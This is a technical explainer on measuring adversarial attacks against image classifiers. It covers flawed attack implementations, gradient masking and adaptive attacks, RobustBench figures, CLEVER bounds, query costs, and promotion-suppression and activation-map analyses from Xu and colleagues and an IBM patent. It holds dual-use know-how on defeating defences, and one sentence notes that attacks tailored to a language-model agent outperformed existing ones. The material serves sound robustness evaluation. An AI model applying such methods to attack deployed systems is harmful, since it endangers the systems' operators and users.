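Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of restarts. An attack can restart from several random points in case the first fails, and the Toolbox version does so five times by default, while the authors' code starts once. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes at budgets the attack has already tried, so the run ends before it gets to smaller ones. The Toolbox version therefore finds perturbations that work but are far larger than necessary. With no limit on passes, the gap would presumably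 shrink.

An attack's original code can score lower than another library's version. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% under l2 and 39.1% under l-infinity, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different loss functions by default.

A third library, TorchAttacks, has a version of APGD that recorded a 5.2% success rate against the undefended CIFAR-10 network under l2, which is the network's error rate without an attack. The program had made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it had not carried out an attack.

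An engineer who saw only that 5.2% might have concluded that the network was extremely robust. A failed attack is evidence of a robust model only if the attack was capable of succeeding. One check is to remove the limit on the size of the change, which should raise a sound attack's success rate to 100%. This check reveals the TorchAttacks fault but misses the problem with the Toolbox version of APGD, which comes close to 100% and is still weak at small budgets. To detect that weakness, the evaluator has to compare the attack with others over the whole curve.

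### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can also fail because of something in the model. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, has a local optimality between 86% and 97% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks under l2, but only 1.2% on the fifth. The fifth network uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This spoils the gradient that FAB relies on. The network is not especially hard to fool, since APGD scores 95.8% on it with far smaller perturbations than FAB finds.

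This is gradient masking, which Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, defines as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, for example because it is tiny, noisy or points the wrong way. The defender may not have intended it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it directly, because the usual way to confirm suspected masking, designing a stronger attack by hand, is slow.

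In Goodfellow's example, a preprocessing step works like a staircase, rounding each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to the next of 255 levels. The pictures look the same and the classifier's answers barely change. But if an attack nudges a pixel from 0.5001 to 0.5002, both values round up to 128/255 and the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixels. The perturbations that fooled the classifier before still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way can use them.

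An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If the defence rounds pixel values, the standard adaptive attack keeps the rounding in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the classifier's gradient without rounding is a good substitute. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. A transfer attack can also get round gradient masking, because it takes its gradients from another model.

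RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, shows how much adaptive attacks matter. Its main test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that evaluators run in the same way on every model. Where somebody has found a more damaging attack on a particular model, RobustBench lists the lower figure as well. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (7.9/255 for k-Winners-Take-All):

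| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked model | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

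Defenses have improved since 2018, and the top model is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the undefended network. It still fails on more than a quarter of images when attacked with changes that most people would struggle to notice. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is harder, and the best model's robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, would rank first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 if AutoAttack were the only test. Adaptive versions of APGD, using the approximation described above, lowered its robust accuracy by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, enough to lose first place on both. Examples transferred from a related model lowered the stable neural ODE's robust accuracy by seven points. For k-Winners-Take-All, RobustBench also lists an adaptive evaluation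 that reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16% robust accuracy.

Most entries near the top show little or no difference between the last two columns. AutoAttack may already be close to the best possible attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks, or nobody may have put much work into attacking them individually, and the ranking can't show which. CAISI's tests of a language-model agent are a reason for caution, because attacks written for that one model did far better than existing ones.

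### Bounds from above and below

For a given image, model and norm, there is a smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call its size the minimum adversarial distortion. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.5 proves that the minimum is at most 0.5, and a better attack can only lower this upper bound.

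A guarantee of safety requires a lower bound, a size below which no perturbation changes the model's answer. Formal verification can prove such a bound mathematically. If a verifier proves that no perturbation up to size 0.2 can fool the model on a given image, and an attack succeeds at 0.5, then the smallest perturbation that fools the model is between 0.2 and 0.5.

For a whole test set, robust accuracy under attack is likewise an upper limit on the true figure, because an untried attack may fool the network on some images that survived. One network in the RobustBench ranking was trained to be easy to verify. Its proved robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 points. That training lowers its clean accuracy to 44.73%, less than half that of the top-ranked model. Proofs are also slow. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018)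 report in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that exact verification of a network with only a few hundred neurons could take hours for a single input. Verifiers have improved since, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

CLEVER, a score from a group that includes IBM researchers, was meant to fill this gap by estimating a lower bound without running an attack. It starts from a theorem. Take again the photograph with logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for frog, where the dog leads the cat by 2. If that lead can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of perturbation, measured in the l2 norm, no perturbation smaller than 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 can make the cat win. If the lead over the frog, which is 4, can shrink by at most 10 per unit, the frog cannot win below 0.4. The smaller number protects against both. In general,

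lower bound = the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (true label's logit − logit of class j) ÷ Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the steepest rate at which that lead can change anywhere in a chosen region around the image, known as the local Lipschitz constant. The bound cannot extend beyond the region.

If Lⱼ is exact, this is a proof. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. It picks random points near the image in batches, computes the gradient at each point, and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then estimates the steepest slope overall using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for estimating extremes from limited data. One experiment used 200 batches of 1,024 points for each image and target.

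On a 121-layer network for ImageNet, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 when the target was the model's second choice and 0.447 when it was the least likely class. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed average perturbations of 0.206 and 0.661 on the same images, so the score was about two thirds of the perturbation the attack needed. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it was closer to one fifth.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and used the staircase to show how wrong the estimate can be. The gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimated slope is also zero and CLEVER gives the model a high robustness score, even if the classifier behind the staircase is fragile.

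The theorem behind CLEVER does not apply to a staircase, because the slope is infinite at each jump. Goodfellow anticipated this objection by replacing the jumps with very steep ramps. The theorem then applies, but the ramps can be made so narrow that random sampling will almost certainly miss them. He also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can produce zero gradients in a network without any staircase. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a high score may mean a robust model or a failed measurement.

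Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER is a white-box tool for a network's own designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase and can ignore the staircase in the backward pass, as an adaptive attacker would. The group tested this on 100 ImageNet images with two masking steps, one that cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. The scores fell by 19% to 28%, which fits the view that neither step makes the network itself more robust. On rounding, they replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the zero gradients that a saturated softmax produces.

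This answers the staircase example only for users who know the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that such a user might get reasonable estimates. His complaint about silent failure stands, because masking is often accidental and users may not know about it. The average scores were below the attack's distances, but they could still be too high, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. If the true minimum for an image were 0.10 and the attack needed 0.21, a score of 0.14 would be below the attack's distance and still too high. CLEVER is useful for comparing similar networks, but an engineer who wants a guarantee has to use a verifier.

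### What a black-box attack costs in queries

All these measures assume the evaluator can compute gradients. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel value at once. A black-box attacker has to estimate a promising direction from the model's outputs on many queries, and each query takes time and may attract attention.

Zheng and colleagues therefore report the success rate, the average number of queries and the median number of queries for each of 29 query-based attacks. These figures need to be read together, because an attack that gives up sooner can succeed less often and still have a lower average. Suppose an attack takes 100 queries on each of 90 images and 5,000 on each of another 10. It has a success rate of 100%, an average of 590 queries and a median of 100. If it gave up after 1,000 queries, its success rate would fall to 90%, and its average over the successes would fall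 to 100, almost six times lower.

The cut-off therefore has to be reported with the result. For untargeted attacks that receive only the winning label, Zheng and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it needed more than 10,000 queries. Some images reached or nearly reached that limit with every attack. When the researchers plotted the model's decisions around such images, the nearest region with a different label was far away.

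The perturbation budget matters just as much. Among attacks that receive the model's scores, none succeeded on more than 31% of ImageNet images at an l-infinity budget of 1/255. At 32/255, one reached 79% and the rest reached 100%. Attacks that receive only a label usually start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, so the natural measure for them is the size of the perturbation left after a given number of queries.

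The most efficient attacks of both kinds take a rough direction from a substitute model and use queries to correct it. An engineer who estimates an attacker's effort from attacks without a substitute will probably overestimate it.

A model that takes many queries to fool is not necessarily robust. Zheng and colleagues found that two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, generally took more queries per successful attack than the older ResNet-50, but attacks with full access to the models defeated all three. Limiting queries per user may slow an outsider down, but it doesn't enlarge the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and an attacker with a good substitute model may need few queries or none.

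## Promotion and suppression: what each part of a perturbation does to the scores

Success rates and security curves describe a perturbation only as a whole. To find out why an attack worked, an engineer has to examine the perturbation's parts separately. Xu and colleagues do this by undoing the attack in one small square of the image at a time and recording how the logits of the true label and the target label change. A part of the perturbation can help the attack by lowering the true label's logit (suppression), raising the target label's logit (promotion), or both.

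### Removing one region at a time

Each square measures 13 by 13 pixels. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 takes, divides exactly into 23 rows of 23 squares, or 529 regions. Let δᵢ be the part of the perturbation inside region *i*. Then x′ − δᵢ is the adversarial example with the original pixels put back in that region and the rest of the attack left in place. Writing Z₀ for the true label's logit and Zₜ for the target's, the measures for each region are:

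suppression: d₀ = max{Z₀(x′ − δᵢ) − Z₀(x′), ξ}

promotion: dₜ = max{Zₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′ − δᵢ), ξ}

total effect: s = d₀ + dₜ

promotion-suppression ratio: r = log₂(dₜ ÷ d₀)

So d₀ is how much the true label's logit rises when the region's perturbation is removed, and dₜ is how much the target's logit falls. The small positive constant ξ replaces any zero or negative change, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers.

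A ratio of 1 means the region promotes the target twice as much as it suppresses the true label, and −1 means the reverse. Xu and colleagues call a region promotion-dominated if its ratio is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced if it is in between. According to IBM's patent, other thresholds can be used, and 1 was chosen because it makes analysis and display easier.

Suppose an adversarial example has logits of 4 for the true label and 9 for the target. The table shows what happens when an evaluator removes the perturbation from each of four regions in turn.

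| Region removed | True logit | Target logit | d₀ | dₜ | Total effect | Ratio | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 | suppression-dominated |
| B | 4.25 | 7 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | promotion-dominated |
| C | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | balanced |
| D | 3.9 | 9.1 | ξ | ξ | 2ξ | 0 | balanced |

Regions C and D have the same ratio but affect the scores differently. Removing D slightly lowers the true label's logit and slightly raises the target's, so D's part of the perturbation, if anything, hindered the attack. Both changes count as negative in the ratio, so ξ replaces each of them and the result is log₂(ξ ÷ ξ) = 0.

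The ratio is therefore meaningful only for regions with a substantial total effect, and an evaluator has to filter out the rest first. Xu and colleagues display only the top 70% of regions by total effect. The patent uses a different cut-off in an experiment that removes weak regions from perturbations. It sorts the regions from weakest to strongest and discards them in that order until they account for 30% of the summed effect.

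The two rules sound alike but can display very different sets of regions. If three of ten regions have the effects of A, B and C and the other seven have an effect of 0.45 each, keeping the top 70% leaves seven regions on the display, four of them weak. The patent's rule discards all seven weak regions, which together make up 32% of the total, and leaves three.

The constant ξ causes another problem that neither filter catches. Suppose removing region E gives logits of 5 and 10. The true label and the target have both risen by 1, so the target still leads by 5 points. If every other logit also rose by 1, the softmax probabilities would be unchanged. Yet d₀ is 1, dₜ is ξ, and with ξ at 0.001 the ratio is about −10. Region E therefore looks like an extreme case of suppression, with a total effect half the size of C's. Adding the two changes without ξ gives 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly shows that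 the region did not help the target win. An evaluator who also records this unadjusted sum can spot such regions from the same logits.

### Does a larger perturbation have a larger effect?

Xu and colleagues tested whether a region's effect on the scores follows the size of the perturbation there. If it did, a map of the perturbation would show the effect, and removing parts of the perturbation would be unnecessary. For each region of their 5,000 adversarial examples, made with four attacks on ResNet and Inception, they compared the logit changes with the l2 norm of the perturbation. Effect followed size fairly closely for three of the attacks and much less closely for the iterative fast gradient sign method.

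The paper presents these correlations as a chart. The patent gives numbers, but from a separate run with 500 adversarial examples. The patent combines d₀ and dₜ both as a sum and as an l2 norm, and the ranges below cover both. The last two columns use the ratio for whole images, which is computed by removing the entire perturbation at once. In the earlier example, the dog's logit fell from 5 to 4 and the cat's rose from 3 to 4.5, so the whole-image ratio is log₂(1.5 ÷ 1), or about 0.6, which counts as balanced.

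| Attack | Correlation, ResNet | Correlation, Inception | Promotion-dominated images, ResNet | Promotion-dominated images, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 0.51–0.52 | 0.24–0.25 | 95.5% | 49.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.55–0.61 | 0.58–0.62 | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| EAD | 0.71 | 0.69–0.70 | 61.8% | 18.3% |
| Structured | 0.69–0.78 | 0.66–0.70 | 61.1% | 13.5% |

The sign-based attack differs because its fixed steps leave most pixels about equally far from their original values. A region of 13 by 13 colour pixels holds 507 values. If each has moved by ε, the perturbation's l2 norm over the region is ε√507, or about 22.5ε, wherever the region lies in the image. The norm therefore varies little between regions, which leaves little variation for a region's effect on the scores to correlate with.

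IBM fairly concludes that the attack is far from optimal, since it perturbs useless regions as much as useful ones. The patent also calls the attack "structure-blind" and says its perturbations have small but similar effects everywhere. The correlations don't establish that the effects are similar, because when perturbation sizes barely vary, the correlation can be low even if the effects are very different.

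For the other attacks, a good correlation is unsurprising. The Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD and the structured attack all penalise the size of the perturbation, so they tend to leave large changes only where those changes help the attack. Even so, a linear correlation of 0.7 means that size accounts for only about half of the variation in effect (0.7² = 0.49), so a map of perturbation size is a poor substitute for measuring the logits.

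The patent states that the structured attack has the highest correlation, but this is true for only one of the two ways of combining the logit changes. For the other, EAD has a higher correlation on both networks.

In the whole-image figures, the mix of promotion and suppression depends on the network as well as the attack. All four attacks produced far fewer promotion-dominated images on Inception than on ResNet. The ratio describes how a perturbation moved two logits, and even a perturbation that failed to change the label would have one. IBM's inference that all four strategies are effective at fooling classifiers therefore doesn't follow from the varied mix.

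The patent's experiment with weak regions is another test of the total effect. The inventors discarded the regions with low scores and reran each attack, allowing it to change only pixels in the remaining regions. The structured attack then needed a smaller perturbation by every norm they measured. The other attacks' perturbations shrank by some norms and grew by others, and the sign-based attack succeeded slightly less often. So the attacks can largely succeed without changing the low-scoring regions. This is limited support for the scores, because a rerun attack can compensate for the discarded regions by changing the remaining ones differently. A region may score low because it has no effect, or because another region has the same effect.

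### When either of two regions would be enough

Suppose the original photograph has logits of 9 for the true label and 4 for the target. The attack perturbs two regions, P and Q. Perturbing either region alone, or both together, changes the logits to 4 and 9. Removing one perturbation doesn't change the logits, because the other is still there. Both regions score like region D, so the filter discards them and the display is blank where the attack is.

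In the opposite case, the attack works only when both regions are perturbed. Removing either one restores the original logits, so each region gets a total effect of 10. The whole perturbation also has a total effect of 10, so adding the two regions' scores counts it twice.

In real networks the overlap will usually be only partial, which produces a smaller version of the same error. A mismatch between the sum of the regions' effects and the effect of the whole perturbation is a warning sign. If regions A to D were the entire perturbation in the earlier example, and the original logits were 9 and 4, the regions' effects would add up to about 6.75, but the whole perturbation's effect would be 10, so the table would leave out some of the attack's effect. The check needs only one more pass through the network, on the original image. It can miss the error when double counting in one place offsets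 overlap in another.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats the perturbed pixels as the players. The reward v(S) for a set of pixels S is the target's logit minus the true label's when only those pixels are perturbed. A region like E, which moves both logits by the same amount, adds nothing to the reward.

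The same method works for regions. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its perturbation goes in, over every possible order of adding the regions:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(regions added before *i*, and *i*) − v(regions added before *i*)]

P and Q can be added in two orders. If P goes in first, it raises the reward from 4 − 9 = −5 to 9 − 4 = 5, a gain of 10, and Q then adds nothing. If Q goes in first, Q adds the 10 and P adds nothing. Each region's average is 5, and the two values sum to the full effect of 10, as Shapley values always do.

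They do not distinguish the two hard cases, however. When both regions are necessary, whichever goes in first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each again averages 5. The difference matters to a defender, since cleaning up one region stops the attack if both are necessary and does nothing if either is enough. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator needs the interaction between the regions:

interaction = v(P and Q) − v(P alone) − v(Q alone) + v(neither)

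The interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 − 5 = −10 when either region alone is enough, and 5 + 5 + 5 − 5 = 10 when both are needed. A positive interaction means the regions achieve more together than separately, which *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) describes as "1+1>2".

Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for 529 regions, because there are 2⁵²⁹ possible sets, a number with 160 digits. Wang, Lin and colleagues approximate the values by cutting each pixel's perturbation into K equal slices. Each slice is small enough for the gradient to give a good estimate of its effect, and one backward pass gives the estimates for every pixel. The method averages these estimates over T random sets of slices for each possible set size, so the number of passes is proportional to n × K × T for n players. Even with K and T at only 10, 529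 regions require about 52,900 passes per image, a hundred times as many as removing each region once.

### Cheaper ways to find hidden regions

An evaluator can also add a region alone to the original photograph instead of removing it from the full perturbation. This test finds P and Q when either is enough, since each gains 10 by itself. It misses them when both are necessary, so it complements the removal test.

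| Test | Scores if either is enough | Scores if both are necessary | Passes for 529 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each region | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 530 |
| Add each region alone | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 530 |
| Remove every pair | 10 for the pair | 10 for the pair | about 140,000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | about 5 and 5 | about 5 and 5 | about 52,900 |

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proved that the first two tests are enough to compute the average interaction over all pairs:

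average interaction = average over *i* of [(effect of removing *i*) − (effect of adding *i* alone)] ÷ (n − 1)

Each effect here is a change in the reward, without ξ. For P and Q, when either is enough, the formula gives (0 − 10) ÷ 1 = −10, as before. Pairs that act in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the separate differences for each region are more useful for diagnosis. If a region has a large effect alone but removing it changes little, another region can probably substitute for it. Testing every pair among 20 such regions takes only 190 more passes.

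That leaves some combinations undetected. Suppose P and Q work only together, and a third region, R, can produce the full effect alone. Removing P changes nothing because R is enough, and adding P alone changes nothing because Q is absent, so both tests give P a score of 0. Its Shapley value is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, because adding P changes the result in one of the six possible orders (after Q and before R). Shapley values are worth the extra computation when an evaluator has to be sure of finding every contributing region, though with sampling that assurance is only approximate.

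Building up a group of regions step by step is a compromise. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) does this to explain ordinary classifications, adding patches of an image until the classifier gets the answer right or removing them until it gets the answer wrong. Applied to a perturbation, the method would start from the original photograph and repeatedly add the region that helps the target most until the label changes. Twenty such steps with 529 regions would take about 10,400 passes. Starting from the original matters because removing either P or Q first from the full perturbation would produce no gain.

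### What later work found about interactions

How often the hard cases arise depends on the attack. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions on average than single-step attacks of roughly equal size. They also found larger interactions in multi-step perturbations than in random noise of the same magnitude. All four attacks in the IBM experiments take many steps, so in those experiments removing one region at a time may exaggerate the effects of cooperating regions more often than it hides interchangeable ones. This inference rests on an average, so it may not hold for a particular image.

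*Proving Common Mechanisms* traces the interactions to the curvature of the model's loss. Under one of its assumptions, the interactions within a perturbation δ add up to δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss rose in a straight line as the perturbation grew, this sum would be zero. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sorts interactions by how many other parts of the input are present, to explain adversarial training as well as attacks.

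Wang, Ren and colleagues found that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well between ResNet and DenseNet networks, in both directions. Adding a penalty on interactions to the attack improved transfer. Their explanation is that parts which depend heavily on each other fit the peculiarities of the network they were built on. If so, region scores from a substitute model may not hold for the deployed one.

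#### Removing natural groups

A square grid can split a group of pixels that work together, so Wang, Lin and colleagues grouped pixels by how strongly they interacted. They started with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, merged neighbouring blocks that interacted strongly, and repeated this to form larger components. The components often didn't match anything a person would name. In a photograph of a girl, one component covered her neck and hair along with areas of no obvious meaning.

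The researchers then removed each component entirely and recorded which of the two logits moved more, a coarser version of the promotion-suppression ratio. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on a set of bird photographs and on Pascal VOC, which contains images of everyday objects. Adversarial training raised the share of components that mainly affected the true label's score in all six comparisons. The share rose from 31.6% to 48.2% for ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, and from 44.0% to 68.4% for ResNet-34 on the birds. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks worked more by lowering the true label's score and less by raising the target's.

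The measure is rougher than that of Xu and colleagues in two respects. It has no balanced category, so a component that moves the logits by 1.00 and 1.01 must count as one type or the other. It also ignores the direction of each change, so a component that raised the true label's score, and thus hindered the attack, would count as suppressing that score. Another limitation is that only neighbouring regions can merge, so two interchangeable regions on opposite sides of an image would remain separate.

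#### Asking what the attack needs

Removing perturbation shows which regions a particular attack used. Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured which regions an attack needs, by forbidding changes in some regions and finding how large the perturbation had to become elsewhere. They divided each image into 8 by 8 regions and computed Shapley values for the reduction in the perturbation's norm. This method needs by far the most computation of those described here, because every set of regions they sampled required a new attack. Unlike removal, it can detect when one region can substitute for another, because a new attack can perturb regions that the original attack did not use.

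The results cast doubt on IBM's description of the sign-based attack. On one portrait, an attack of this type perturbed the whole image evenly, but the regions that mattered were mainly on the face.

The researchers found that the important regions were similar for the sign-based and Carlini-Wagner attacks, although the perturbations looked different. The overlap score, which is 1 for identical maps, ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 for importance and from 0.47 to 0.67 for perturbation size. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5, so the perturbations overlapped little more than they would by chance, and the importance maps agreed moderately. Each figure came from only ten samples.

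### Reading local scores without removing anything

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) instead computes a separate set of logits for each position on a coarse grid over the image. Many classifiers, including ResNet and Inception, compute a list of features for each position, average these lists over the image, and convert the average into logits. Because the conversion is linear, an evaluator can convert each position's list separately, and the average of the results equals the classifier's original logits.

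For example, three of four positions might have logits of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", while the fourth has 1 for "cat" and 10 for "dog". The averages are 4.75 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the attack succeeds even though the highest single logit is for "dog". The paper illustrates this with a targeted attack towards the label "sombrero". Positions switched to that label one after another, until their combined score outweighed the correct evidence elsewhere.

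Running the model once on the original image and once on the adversarial example shows promotion and suppression at every position. The average of these changes exactly equals the change in the image's logits, even when parts of the perturbation interact. But each position's features depend on a wide area of the photograph, so a changed score at one position may come from a perturbation some distance away. The local scores show where the attack's effects appear in the network's last layer. To find which pixels caused them, an engineer still has to remove part of the perturbation and run the model again.

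## Location: where a perturbation falls on an activation map

A class activation map is a heat map of the local logits for one class, laid over the image. Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced these maps in 2016 to find the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a classifier's score for a given label. Xu and colleagues use them to check whether a perturbation falls on those parts.

### Computing the four maps

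A classifier such as ResNet or Inception computes the strength of each learned feature at every position on a coarse grid. If Aₖ(i) is the strength of feature *k* at position *i*, and wₖ is the weight that the final layer gives feature *k* when it scores class *c*, the map for class *c* is

M(i) = w₁A₁(i) + w₂A₂(i) + … + wₖAₖ(i), summed over all features

The average of M over all positions equals the logit of class *c*, apart from a constant that many networks add. Software then stretches the map to the size of the image. On Inception v3, the original grid has only 8 by 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a patch of the image about 37 pixels wide. This is almost three times the width of the squares in which Xu and colleagues measure promotion and suppression.

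A hypothetical network has two features, which it weights 2 and 1 for "dog" and 1 and 3 for "cat". In the original photograph, the first feature has strengths of 4, 2, 0 and 0 across the four positions, and the second has strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 1. An attack weakens the first feature at position 1 from 4 to 2 and strengthens the second at position 4 from 1 to 3.

| Image and label | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average (logit) |
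|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "dog" | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, "dog" | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Original, "cat" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial, "cat" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The two maps for the true label show suppression, mainly at position 1, and the two for the target label show promotion at position 4. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered an image of a badger so that the model labeled it "computer". The strongest part of the badger map faded, and part of the computer map grew stronger.

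IBM considers the original image's map for the true label and the adversarial image's map for the target label the most informative of the four, because the other two have low scores. Those two maps are enough to show where the evidence for each label lies, but an engineer needs all four on the same colour scale to see what the attack changed. If the software scaled each map separately, the original image's "cat" map, which peaks at 4, would look as intense as the adversarial image's "cat" map, which peaks at 9.

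### The interpretability score

To put a number on the overlap, Xu and colleagues turn a map into a mask B, which is 1 at every pixel where the map reaches a threshold ν and 0 elsewhere. The interpretability score is the norm of the perturbation inside the mask divided by its total norm:

interpretability score = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ ÷ ‖δ‖₂

The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which removes everything outside the mask. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does. Despite its name, the score measures overlap, and a high score doesn't mean a person could understand the perturbation.

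For example, the perturbation (3, 4, 0, 0) has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the mask covers only the first pixel, the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If it covers only the second, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The square of the score is the share of the squared perturbation that lies inside the mask, so the two scores add up to 1.4 rather than 1. A score of 0.8 means that 64% lies inside, and a score of 0.6 means that 36% lies inside and most of it lies outside.

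A perturbation can also score well above zero by chance. If it changes every pixel equally and the mask covers 30% of the image, the score is √0.3, or about 0.55, wherever the mask lies. If the mask covers half the image, the score is 0.71. To correct for this, an evaluator can divide the squared score by the share of the image that the mask covers. An evenly spread perturbation then always gets 1, and a score of 0.8 with a 30% mask becomes 0.64 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.1 times the even share.

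Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the 70% quantile of the map, so the mask always covers the strongest 30% of the pixels. IBM's patent gives 0.5 as a practical threshold but doesn't state the map's scale. If the scale runs from 0 to the map's peak, the mask covers every pixel with at least half the peak value, so the mask's size varies from image to image.

The choice of threshold can change the score. Suppose the four positions in the earlier table are single pixels and the perturbation is again (3, 4, 0, 0). The original image's activation map for "dog" is (8, 4, 1, 1). The 70% quantile selects only the first pixel, which gives a score of 0.6, while a threshold of half the peak value selects the first two, which gives a score of 1. Scores from the paper and the patent are therefore not comparable unless the masks are the same size.

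### Which attacks score highest

Xu and colleagues computed the score for 5,000 images on ResNet. The structured attack scored highest and the iterative fast gradient sign method lowest, both on the original image's map for the true label and on the adversarial image's map for the target label. Results were similar with two other kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. Grad-CAM++ builds on Grad-CAM, which computes the weights from gradients so that activation maps work on networks without the final averaging step. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the network's class score changes. IBM reports the same highest- and lowest-scoring attacks from its run with 500 images on ResNet and Inception.

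The sign-based attack scores low almost entirely because it changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount, which keeps its score close to the chance level whichever parts of the image the classifier relies on. The structured attack's high score is more informative, because a concentrated perturbation could miss the mask completely.

A high score doesn't make an attack strong. On ResNet, the structured attack scored higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but its perturbations were larger, with an average l2 norm of 1.25 against 0.70.

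Overlap with the target label's map is also weaker evidence than overlap with the true label's map. The network computes the target map from the adversarial image, so the map tends to be strongest where the attack created evidence for the target. In the table above, the "cat" map peaks at position 4 only because the attack strengthened a feature there. The true label's map comes from the original image, so the perturbation cannot influence it.

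### Reading the overlay

The interpretability score covers the whole image, so Xu and colleagues overlay each square's promotion-suppression ratio on the activation map to show what each part of the perturbation does. White squares mainly suppress the true label, black squares mainly promote the target, and grey squares do both. The map runs from blue, where the label has the least support, to red, where it has the most.

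In one example, the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the classifier label a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. White squares cover the spaniel's face, where the original's map for "Japanese spaniel" is strongest. Black squares cover an area that the network now treats as a bullfrog's face. An engineer can infer that the attack removed evidence for the dog in the first area and added evidence for the frog in the second. Grey squares mark places where the perturbation did both.

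Xu and colleagues attacked the same photograph with two targets, "acoustic guitar" and "desktop computer", and the black squares fell in different places for each. In a photograph that contained both a hamster and a cup, an attack from "hamster" to "cup" suppressed the hamster and promoted the cup. Grey squares dominated when both labels depended on the same part of the image, as when an attack changed the label from "bald eagle" to "hen".

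The colour of each square shows how the logits change when software removes that square's perturbation. The software does not use the activation map to calculate the colours, so a black square can lie in a blue part of the target's map. IBM's patent could mislead readers about this, because it describes a black square as a place that the classifier is most likely to recognise as the target, and a white one as a place that most resembles the true label. Black squares usually lie in the red parts of the target's map, but this is an empirical finding, and the display is useful partly because it can reveal exceptions.

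In another of IBM's examples, four attacks each made the model classify the same photograph of a plow as a "bathtub". All four suppressed the strongest part of the map for "plow", but the Carlini-Wagner and structured attacks promoted "bathtub" in clearly different places. An overlay therefore shows how only one attack worked, and a different attack on the same image may need a different defence.

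### Confining the attack

A picture of overlap doesn't establish that the location matters. Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by rerunning attacks with most of the image off limits. First they allowed changes only in the regions with large effects on the logits, as in the patent's experiment with weak regions. These are the average results on ResNet, where an image has 268,203 colour values:

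| Attack | Values changed, whole image | Values changed, confined | l2 norm, whole image | l2 norm, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
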